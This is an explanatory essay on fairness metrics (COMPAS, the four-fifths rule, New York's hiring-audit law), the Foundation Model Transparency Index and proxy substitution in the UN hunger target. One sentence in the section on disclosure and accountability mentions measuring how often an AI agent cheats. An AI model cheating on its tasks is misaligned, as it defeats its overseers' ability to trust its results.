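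The bank could equalize the false positive rates, but another measure would get worse. If it lowered group A's rate to 5 percent while keeping the flags 80 percent reliable, it would miss 400 of that group's 500 defaulters, a false negative rate of 80 percent. It could instead set both the false positive and false negative rates at 20 percent in each group. It would then flag 160 good borrowers and 160 defaulters in group B, so only half of the flags there would be correct, compared with 80 percent in group A.

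The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never flags a good borrower. Otherwise, a more accurate model helps somewhat. With a PPV of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the false positive rates would be about 4.2 and 1.1 percent. Far fewer people would be wrongly refused, but the risk would still be about four times as high in group A.

### The COMPAS dispute

A public argument about this began before most of the people involved knew about the mathematics. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The reporters used records of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, and concluded that the program was biased.

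Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate whether they were Black or white. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, found that COMPAS satisfied a related property called calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in each group.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their figures broadly right. Within two years, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, the identity shows that even if PPVs and FNRs had been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to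 reoffend. Some critics had objected that ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk, when 7 would have been a better cutoff, but the gap remained at 7.

The dispute was about which kind of equality matters, and the answer depends partly on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which every high-risk defendant gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. If the rates are 20 and 5 percent and the extra time is 12 months, that difference is 1.8 months per person. If a high-risk score led to help with housing or drug treatment instead, a false positive would be a benefit, and the same gap would favor the group that ProPublica thought COMPAS harmed.

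The base rates were also open to question, because recorded reoffending depends partly on where officers patrol. The identity holds for any base rates, so a court can't use it to check whether 51 and 39 percent are accurate.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators were using a simple fairness ratio long before the debate over COMPAS. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can discriminate unlawfully without intending to if its hiring requirements disproportionately screen out one racial group and are not adequately related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Federal agencies needed a practical way to decide which employers to examine, so in 1978 they adopted guidelines that included the four-fifths rule.

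The rule is, in effect, demographic parity with a tolerance. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. Because that is below 0.8, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a substantially lower selection rate.

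The agencies call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition". They say this in their official questions and answers, which make up the *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. One question is whether the rule means they will tolerate up to 20 percent discrimination, and they answer no.

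They also give examples where the ratio misleads. Suppose that rejecting everyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94, which looks acceptable. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and in a large sample the agencies would count this as adverse impact. Conversely, an employer that selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women gets a ratio of 0.67, which means almost nothing with so few people.

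The regulation (EEOC, 2024) adds considerations that a ratio of selection rates cannot capture. A small gap can count against an employer whose conduct discouraged women or minorities from applying, and a large gap may be excusable if a special recruiting program brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If an employer has kept no figures and has fewer members of a group in the job than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

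A bad ratio only starts the inquiry. The employer can then defend the test by showing that it is valid, for instance that people who score well on it do the job better. The employer is also supposed to look for alternatives and prefer one that works about as well and excludes fewer people.

### From a rule of thumb to a definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how computer scientists turned this rule into a fairness metric. The original text describes what enforcement agencies will generally regard as evidence. Researchers left out the agencies, so a low ratio stopped being evidence of disparate impact and became disparate impact. They replaced "selection" with "positive outcome", which let them apply the rule to loans or bail. They reduced several racial groups to two, and they made the majority the reference group, whether or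 not it had the highest rate. A data set then has disparate impact if:

P(yes | minority) / P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

These changes can change the result. If an employer selects 40 percent of the majority and 60 percent of a minority, the formula gives 1.5 and raises no concern. Under the guidelines, the agencies would divide 40 by 60, get 0.67 and ask why the majority was doing badly. The formula also counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a failure, while the agencies treat it as a pass in their examples. Watkins and colleagues point out that counting rejections instead of acceptances also changes the ratio, as happened with the arrest records.

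The larger loss is the rest of the legal procedure, in which each step depends on the facts of the case. Someone who claims that New York discriminates against women when hiring firefighters for Brooklyn has to choose a comparison population, which might be Brooklyn or the whole city. A court will want a suitable statistical test, and usually gives it more weight than the four-fifths ratio. The employer can argue business necessity, and the parties may then dispute whether a less discriminatory method was available.

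Watkins and colleagues found the formula built into popular fairness toolkits, which developers use to check their models. A developer can therefore get a reading for "disparate impact" in seconds without anyone asking whether the model's criteria have much to do with the job. Watkins and colleagues are perhaps too dismissive when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They deliberately leave aside how regulators use the original rule, and a quick ratio is a sensible way to find cases worth investigating. Their complaint is persuasive when someone stops investigating because the ratio is above 0.8.

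### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City put a similar ratio into Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores résumés, when employers or employment agencies use them for hiring or promotion in the city.

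DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor test its AI hiring tool every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates it will use the tool. The notice must explain what qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

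The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's rules also require ratios for combinations such as Black women.

The city's law doesn't require employers to reach a ratio of 0.8 or any other value. This avoids turning the rule of thumb into a definition of fairness, but an employer with a very low ratio faces no direct consequence under the law beyond having to publish it. Under the federal guidelines, the same employer would face questions about whether the tool was valid and whether a better one existed.

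#### What the ratio ignores

Suppose a résumé tool accepts 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the women's acceptance rate to the men's is 0.75, whether the tool penalizes career breaks or checks for a license the job requires. The ratio would rise to 1 if the employer accepted another 100 women at random, but most of the women the tool had wrongly rejected would be no better off. Choosing all applicants at random would also produce a ratio close to 1.

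The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could pass without being flagged. The ratio also excludes people who saw the advertisement and decided not to apply.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who are auditors themselves, call the required tests a minimum and discuss problems with the groups they cover, the reliability of the data and the impact ratios. Their firm sells broader audits, so it could benefit from a stricter law, but their criticisms match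 the other evidence.

#### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

These figures don't show that 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters only take the score into account may be exempt, and outsiders can't check. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants. An employer that gets an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to decide that the law never covered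 it. If employers do this, the published audits will look better than the tools in general use.

The law hasn't done much for applicants either. The investigators found it "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating" to look for the notices and audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organizations behind it, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

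#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Unsurprisingly, the department received very few complaints, and the small number is weak evidence of how often employers broke the law.

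The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review covered the hundreds of companies that had published nothing.

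The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audits and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

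The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a much more aggressive approach and set up a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions. Better enforcement would also lead companies to publish more ratios without changing what those ratios measure.

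### What developers do in practice

Most developers are not subject to a law like New York's, so they must decide for themselves what to check. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who develop AI software, with experience in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, but later discussed sensitive attributes, data quality and responsibility. They described steps such as plotting the data, cleaning it, and adding examples of missing groups. But they applied these steps inconsistently and often failed to document the system's fairness requirements. When time was short, they tended to put deadlines, model performance and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

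Twenty-six interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and people may describe their own work generously. Still, the participants' complaints about unclear definitions are easy to believe. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement from earlier research that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer who took this literally couldn't let the bank consider income. Even their own paper uses terms inconsistently, treating demographic parity and statistical parity as the same thing in one place and saying in another that a system is very unlikely to achieve both.

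### Fairness in generated text and images

The loan formulas are also hard to apply to models that write text or make pictures. The formulas need a decision, such as a refusal, and error rates and PPV also need an outcome that can show the decision was wrong. A request for a story about an engineer has no correct answer, so no story can be counted as a false positive.

Researchers have developed many substitutes. Truong and colleagues cite a survey that identified 15 metrics for generated content alone, and they describe three approaches. Some metrics count associations, such as how often a story about an engineer uses "he" instead of "she". Others change "she" to "he" in a request and use a second program to compare the two answers, for example on how much detail each contains. The simplest count words from a list of insults and compare how often they appear for different groups. Other metrics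 examine a model's internal representations or the probabilities it assigns to words, but Truong and colleagues consider measures of the output more reliable.

Each approach has its own version of the base rate problem. If 80 percent of engineers are men, a model that writes "he" in 80 percent of its stories about engineers matches the workforce, while one that writes "he" in half of them matches an ideal of equal representation. A researcher has to decide which is fair before using the count to measure bias. The programs used to judge a model's output can also be unfair. Truong and colleagues mention research in which toxicity detectors flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other content because they did not account for differences in dialect and culture. Different metrics for the same bias sometimes give contradictory results, and no identity like Chouldechova's explains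 exactly why.

### Whether context can choose the formula

Many researchers reply that nobody needs one formula for every situation. Demographic parity may suit hiring or university admissions, where the law sometimes calls for similar acceptance rates, but Chouldechova thought it hard to justify for predicting crime. When a false positive means months in jail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, equal false positive rates seem more important. If a bank wants to be sure its loan officers treat a flag the same way for everyone, it should compare positive predictive value (PPV) across groups.

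Truong and colleagues provide a way to state this choice. Their principle, Fair Equality of Chances, requires a benefit to have the same distribution in every group among people who are alike in the ways that can justify a difference:

F(benefit | group s, factors d) = F(benefit | group s′, factors d)

Here s and s′ are any two groups, and d stands for the justifying factors. Suppose the benefit is getting a loan. If the bank decides that nothing can justify a difference, d drops out and the condition becomes demographic parity. If it decides that only a person's ability to repay counts, the condition becomes equal error rates. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding what can justify treating people differently. Context can help with that decision. For example, missed payments count against a loan applicant but have no bearing on who should see a job advertisement.

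This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the conflict makes the formulas useless. But it assumes that people who understand the context will agree about it, and the two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed even though they were looking at the same courts in the same county.

Critics also object that the formulas leave out some of what people mean by fairness. Two banks could have identical refusal rates, error rates and PPVs, but treat applicants differently in other ways. One tells applicants why it refused them, corrects mistakes in their files and reopens old cases when it finds a fault in its model. The other does none of this. Most people would say the first bank treats its applicants more fairly, but every formula above gives both banks the same result.

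A fairness formula also leaves out history. Group A may default more often because lenders refused its members for decades, leaving them with fewer savings to get through a bad year, or because it includes more young people. The base rate is 50 percent either way, but someone deciding what the bank owes group A would probably want to know the reason. The federal guidelines do allow agencies to consider history. If an employer used to hire Black workers only as laborers and white workers only as skilled craftsmen, the agencies may examine a test that helps continue that pattern, even when the employer's overall hiring figures look fine.

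Defenders of measurement could answer that procedure is easy enough to measure. A regulator could record how many refused applicants got a reason, how long corrections took, and how many people eventually got their loans. These records would address much of the objection about procedure and some of the objection about remedy. They would help less with the objection about history, because people disagree about what past discrimination requires of a bank today. Using them would also mean giving up on a single formula, since someone would have to weigh prompt corrections against unequal error rates.

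The 1978 guidelines combined a number with judgment better than most of what followed. Officials used the ratio to decide where to look and the rest of the text to decide what to ask. The federal government is now dismantling that system. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with the Civil Rights Act, and the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In October the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review described an official timetable with a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, and noted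 that the EEOC's action would not bind other agencies.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue regardless of what the EEOC decides. The ratio will also remain in fairness toolkits and in New York's law. If the withdrawal goes through, an employer with a ratio of 0.75 will no longer have the EEOC's guidelines on what to do next.

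## Whether published information amounts to transparency

A job candidate in New York who finds the bias audit of an employer's hiring software learns how often it selected women and men, but not why it rejected her. Both she and a candidate who never found the audit could fairly complain about a lack of transparency.

People use "transparency" to mean at least four things. It can mean publishing facts, such as which data a model learned from. It can mean explaining a decision, as when a bank tells an applicant which parts of her file led to a refusal. It can also mean that the applicant understands the explanation, or that someone can act on it, for instance by getting a mistake corrected. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a bank could publish its whole model without explaining any refusals, and an appeals officer could reverse a refusal even if the bank had published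 nothing.

Stanford HAI treats transparency, explainability and contestability as separate dimensions of responsible AI. Its definitions don't require anyone to check that people understood an explanation. It also says the standardized data needed to track explainability over time do not exist. Most current indicators concern the publication of information.

| What people may want | Indicators that capture some of it | What those indicators miss |
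|---|---|---|
| Facts are published | Most of the Foundation Model Transparency Index; the AI Safety Index's information-sharing domain; New York's posted audits | Whether anyone can find and use the facts |
| A decision can be explained | Fidelity and completeness, two technical tests of explanations | Whether the reader can follow the explanation |
| The affected person understands | Comprehension tests; people's ratings of their own understanding | Whether she can change the outcome |
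| Someone can act | New York's notices on requesting an alternative process; the Foundation Model Transparency Index's items on reporting flaws | Whether complaints and requests succeed |

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that companies adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores their developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, most of which concern the developer's flagship model. Each yes earns one point.

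*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 on what happens afterwards, such as usage policies and monitoring. A company generally earns the point for publishing an answer, whatever the answer is, so a developer that reports very high energy use gets the same point as one that reports very low use.

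For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves and sent the results to ten developers. All ten responded and eight contested their scores, according to *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* In 2024 the researchers instead asked companies to fill in a report, which could include facts the companies had not published before. Of the 19 companies they contacted, 14 submitted one. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed to. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered important, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

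Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 scores. Companies can then clarify their answers or disclose more, which raised the 2025 scores by an average of 9.7 points.

For the six companies that sent no report in 2025, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of public documents. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. An ordinary customer has little chance of finding published information that specialists overlooked.

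The table gives the scores of every company in the 2025 edition, plus Hugging Face and its partners, who came first in 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
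| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | – |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

### Why the average rose and then fell

The questions stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, so the rise in scores came mostly from the new reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, calculate that newly published information added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. The public now had the model's first model card (a standard summary document) and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training it, but the model was no easier to understand.

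The average score on data labor, the human work of producing and labeling training data, rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because more companies reported that they used no outside workers. Excluding those companies, the average was 36 percent.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. They kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Many indicators became stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and a company that lacks a figure can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

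The average score fell about 17 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because the companies changed. The nine that took part in both years fell about six points, from an average of 55.3 to 49.2, which reflects both stricter questions and less disclosure. The other 11 points came from replacing five companies that had averaged about 63 with four newcomers that averaged 21.5.

Transparency did decline in some areas, though the averages can't show by how much. On questions that had not changed, AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much data it trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, having published one for Llama 2. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind, but its title omits that caveat, and the institute's annual report says simply that AI companies grew less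 transparent.

The revision also changed who is expected to act on the information. The earlier list covered whether developers disclosed a way to seek redress for harm, whether they disclosed a way to appeal when the company enforced its rules against a user, and whether they told users they were dealing with AI. All three items are gone from the 2025 list, whose new items include rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, and whistleblowing policies. These help experts and employees raise problems, but they do little for a person harmed by a model's output. Yet Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* had given consumers' need to seek redress as one reason for having an index.

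### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism appeared in October 2023, soon after the first edition. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023) argued that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and that a firm could hire people to write something about every item on the list, which made transparency "a mostly pay-to-win game". The open research group EleutherAI hosts a corrected version of the paper.

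Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from an open research collaboration. By their count, more than ten questions, such as how many people the model affected, made no sense for a model anyone could download. They gave it a score of 85 instead of the official 53. They had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check their examples. They also complained that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its training data earned only three points out of 100.

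The Index's researchers replied that open weights help a developer score on six indicators. The critics answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points. On privacy, the researchers said they would give points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to deny things it had obviously never done.

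This second reply shows a weakness in the method. A developer earns a point only if it makes an explicit statement, even when it has nothing to hide. The researchers have since dealt with some of the other complaints. Lambert reviewed the 2025 indicators before publication, and a developer that rents its computers no longer loses points just because the cloud company keeps the energy figures.

In 2025, the startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored higher than Google, Amazon and Meta, which also weakens the charge that companies can get a high score by spending more. Effort clearly matters, though. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, because companies that didn't write their own reports also did somewhat worse on six items that anyone could check.

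IBM, the top scorer, gave real information even though it copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout, apparently to score well. It was the only company to name its licensed data sources, and one of two to disclose what its model cost to build, about $10 million.

### Eight easy points

A company can still raise its score without giving people the information they need. Suppose the bank wants a language model to check applicants' payslips, and a developer advertises that its model got 94 percent on a public test of reading financial documents. The bank's auditor wants to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorized the answers. The Index has an indicator for this, train-test overlap, worth one point.

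The developer starts with 40 points and doesn't publish the overlap. It does publish eight other things:

- the company that provides its computing power
- a roadmap of future models
- the stages of a typical release
- its five main distribution channels
- the technical protocols its agents support
- its system for numbering versions
- an organization chart
- its process for enforcing its usage policy

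Its score rises to 48, which would have put it fourth in 2025, just ahead of Anthropic. The auditor still can't tell what the 94 percent means. A rival that also started at 40 and published only the overlap would answer her question but score only 41.

Bommasani and colleagues noticed in 2024 that developers sometimes answered only "the least onerous indicators" on a topic. Of the 14 developers assessed, 12 described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated the risk of unintentional harm and four the risk of deliberate misuse. In 2025, all 13 companies assessed published their terms of use and a change log, but none adequately disclosed the overlap between their training and test data.

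The auditor could measure the overlap herself if she had the training data. Downloading an open model wouldn't necessarily give her that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

This auditor would benefit if train-test overlap were given more weight, but someone investigating why a model's answers suddenly changed would rather know how the developer numbers its versions.

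### Accurate explanations that don't help

None of the Index's 100 indicators covers whether a developer can explain a particular output. The closest is whether users can see the text that some models generate while working toward an answer. Researchers who study explanations have more direct measures.

Suppose the bank replaces its table of points with a model too complicated for anyone to read. It could explain the model with a simpler rule that usually gives the same result. Fidelity is the degree to which such an explanation matches the model. If the rule "refuse anyone with two missed payments" agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 95 percent. But a refused applicant may be one of the other 50, whom the rule would have accepted. The rule may also match the model's decisions without giving the real reason for them. For example, the model may penalize certain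 postcodes where people tend to have missed payments.

Completeness has several meanings. In the one that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan set out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), an explanation divides a result among the facts that went into it, and the parts have to add up:

sum of all contributions = applicant's score − baseline score

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 65 percent and a baseline applicant's at 20 percent. To be complete, an explanation of her score has to account for the difference of 45 percentage points. It could assign 30 points to missed payments, 10 to low income and 5 to her postcode. But assigning 10 to missed payments, 10 to low income and 25 to her postcode would also add up to 45, so completeness alone doesn't show that the bank has given her the right reasons.

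Neither measure involves asking the applicant anything. The easiest way to include her is to ask how well she thinks she understands the explanation, but people tend to overrate their understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave additive explanations like these to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. An explanation can therefore be complete and earn good ratings from people who couldn't use it to predict what the model will do.

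Even people who can predict a model's output may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's full formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its predictions were effectively the same. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

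People who saw the model's full formula, which used two facts, were better at guessing its predictions but did not follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see its formula were less able to correct the mistake than people who couldn't. The researchers thought information overload was the likely cause.

The formula on the screen was the model itself, so no explanation could have been more faithful. Yet seeing it made people worse at catching the model's errors, which is what a loan officer would most need it for. The participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and a refused applicant might study her own case more carefully. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that showing its staff more of the model will help them catch errors. To find out, it would have to test them on cases where the model is wrong.

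### Whether disclosure leads to accountability or replaces it

Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and still argue that publication has to come first, because nobody can check a claim without facts. Their best example is security. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting their models' weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about this protection by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 disclosed their protections, some in response to the Index's requests. Outside experts can now question whether those measures are adequate.

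Other checks need some kind of access, but publication is only one way to provide it. ProPublica's reporters could test COMPAS without its formula. Gray Swan can count how often an agent cheats without seeing its training data. A regulator can read confidential documents, which do not count toward the Index because it covers only public information.

Critics make the opposite argument, that disclosure replaces accountability. A company could cite its high transparency score to argue that proposed compulsory inspections are unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues warn of this in their own paper, calling it transparency-washing, and accept that transparency alone is not enough. New York's hiring law, which sets no minimum ratio, shows that disclosure can fail to produce accountability. To show that disclosure replaced accountability there, critics would need evidence that the city would otherwise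 have passed a stronger law.

Publication seems most useful when readers can act on what they learn. In the 2025 Index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23, and the seven that do both averaged 30. These groups are small, but Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that businesses that build on a model want to know about its data and testing because they take on some of its risks. Some developers had told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers asked them to. A business that doesn't like the answers can buy from another developer, but a refused loan applicant never chose the bank's model, so published facts about it will probably help her only if a regulator, a court or a journalist uses them on her behalf.

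## What happens when a substitute is measured instead

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts published facts because researchers can count them. Finding out whether anyone has used those facts to hold a company to account is much harder. Publication is therefore a proxy for accountability, which is useful as long as people remember the difference. Once they have budgets and deadlines, they often forget it and plan around the count, pay to increase it and report an increase as success. This is proxy substitution, in which a convenient measure first represents a goal and then replaces it.

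### Eleven studies of the Millennium Development Goals

The Power of Numbers Project, a set of 11 MDG studies that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues brought together, provides detailed evidence of this kind of substitution. Sixteen scholars and practitioners traced the origin of each goal or target, its effects on policy and on people's thinking, and the other indicators the UN could have used. They studied effects on international policy, not on particular countries, and judged them by human rights and human development standards, such as equality and participation.

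Every target drew attention away from other important aims, whether or not it attracted money. Many indicators were also badly chosen. One of the three child mortality indicators was the share of children vaccinated against measles, although measles caused only about 4 percent of deaths among under-fives. The researchers who studied that goal suspect that the UN chose this indicator because vaccinating against measles is easy. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues conclude that target-setting is "a valuable but a limited and blunt tool".

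Any short list of targets leaves most things out, so it is not very surprising that every study found some neglected aim. The case studies are more useful for showing how the aims were narrowed, which differed a good deal between hunger, education and reproductive health.

### Hunger measured in calories

At the 1996 World Food Summit, governments said everyone should always have access to enough safe and nutritious food for an active and healthy life. They also promised to halve the number of hungry people by 2015. A background paper for the summit put the number at 839 million, so the target was about 420 million, according to The Conversation's *Hunger games*. The Millennium Development Goals changed the promise to halving the proportion of hungry people, which is easier to achieve when the population is growing.

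The UN chose two indicators of hunger, the share of young children who were underweight and the share of people who got too few calories. Its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates the second without asking anyone whether they are hungry. As FAO (2012) explains, the agency first works out how many calories a country's food supply provides per person, then estimates how unevenly people share this food, using household surveys where they exist. Finally, it sets a minimum energy requirement based on people's age, sex and height, and calculates what share of the population usually gets less.

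The calorie minimum is set for a sedentary life, and the estimate covers a whole year. A farm laborer who eats only enough for a day at a desk therefore doesn't count as hungry. A family also doesn't count if it goes hungry for two months and eats normally for the other ten, or if it gets enough calories from rice alone but lacks vitamins. FAO acknowledges that the indicator captures a narrow concept.

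In 2012 FAO changed its method for estimating undernourishment and recalculated the figures back to 1990. The previous year's report had put the number of undernourished people in developing countries at 833 million in 1990–92 and 866 million in 2009, a rise of 4 percent. The new figures were 980 million and 853 million, a fall of 13 percent.

The largest revision accounted for food lost between wholesalers and households. It added 111 million people to the 1990–92 figure and 125 million to the 2009 figure, so it barely affected the trend. New estimates of food supply affected the trend more, adding 12 million people in 1990–92 and removing 66 million in 2009. Changes to population data and to the statistical model also helped turn the rise into a fall.

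FAO had good reasons to revise its figures. Governments had asked for a review, and experts had found that the basic method was sound but needed better data. An earlier estimate that hunger had passed one billion in 2009 had proved far too high. FAO's statistics director called it "in a way a mistake", according to *UN Lowers Estimate Of World’s Hungry*. But the new figures also brought the MDG target much closer. The proportion of undernourished people had fallen from 23.2 to 14.9 percent, and FAO's *Undernourishment around the world in 2012* (2012) described the 11.6 percent target as within reach. The number of hungry people, which governments had promised in Rome to halve, had fallen by only 13 percent.

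FAO also published what happens if people need more energy than a sedentary life requires:

| Activity level assumed | Undernourished, 1990–92 | Undernourished, 2010–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sedentary (the official indicator) | 980 million (23.2%) | 852 million (14.9%) |
| Normal | 1,521 million (35.4%) | 1,520 million (26.5%) |
| Intense | 2,236 million (52.0%) | 2,566 million (44.7%) |

The number of hungry people fell, stayed the same or rose, depending on how hard FAO assumed people worked. The figure in the last row is certainly too high, since not everyone does heavy labor, and the proportion of people who were hungry fell in all three rows. Still, a politician could find an official figure to support saying that hunger had declined or that it hadn't. In *Revised hunger estimates accelerate apparent progress towards the MDG hunger target*, Butler (2015) accepts that the new method may be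 an improvement. But he complains that the revision, together with the earlier switch from numbers to proportions, made the world look more successful than it would have under the original promise.

Hunger became a political priority only after food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Amy Orr argue in *The MDG Hunger Target and the Competing Frameworks of Food Security* that the target had more influence on the kind of help people offered than on hunger's political priority. The Rome plan had included support for small farmers, social safety nets and more power for women. Later initiatives favored food supplements and other technical measures that could produce results quickly. The indicators probably encouraged this, though large donors may have preferred quick results anyway.

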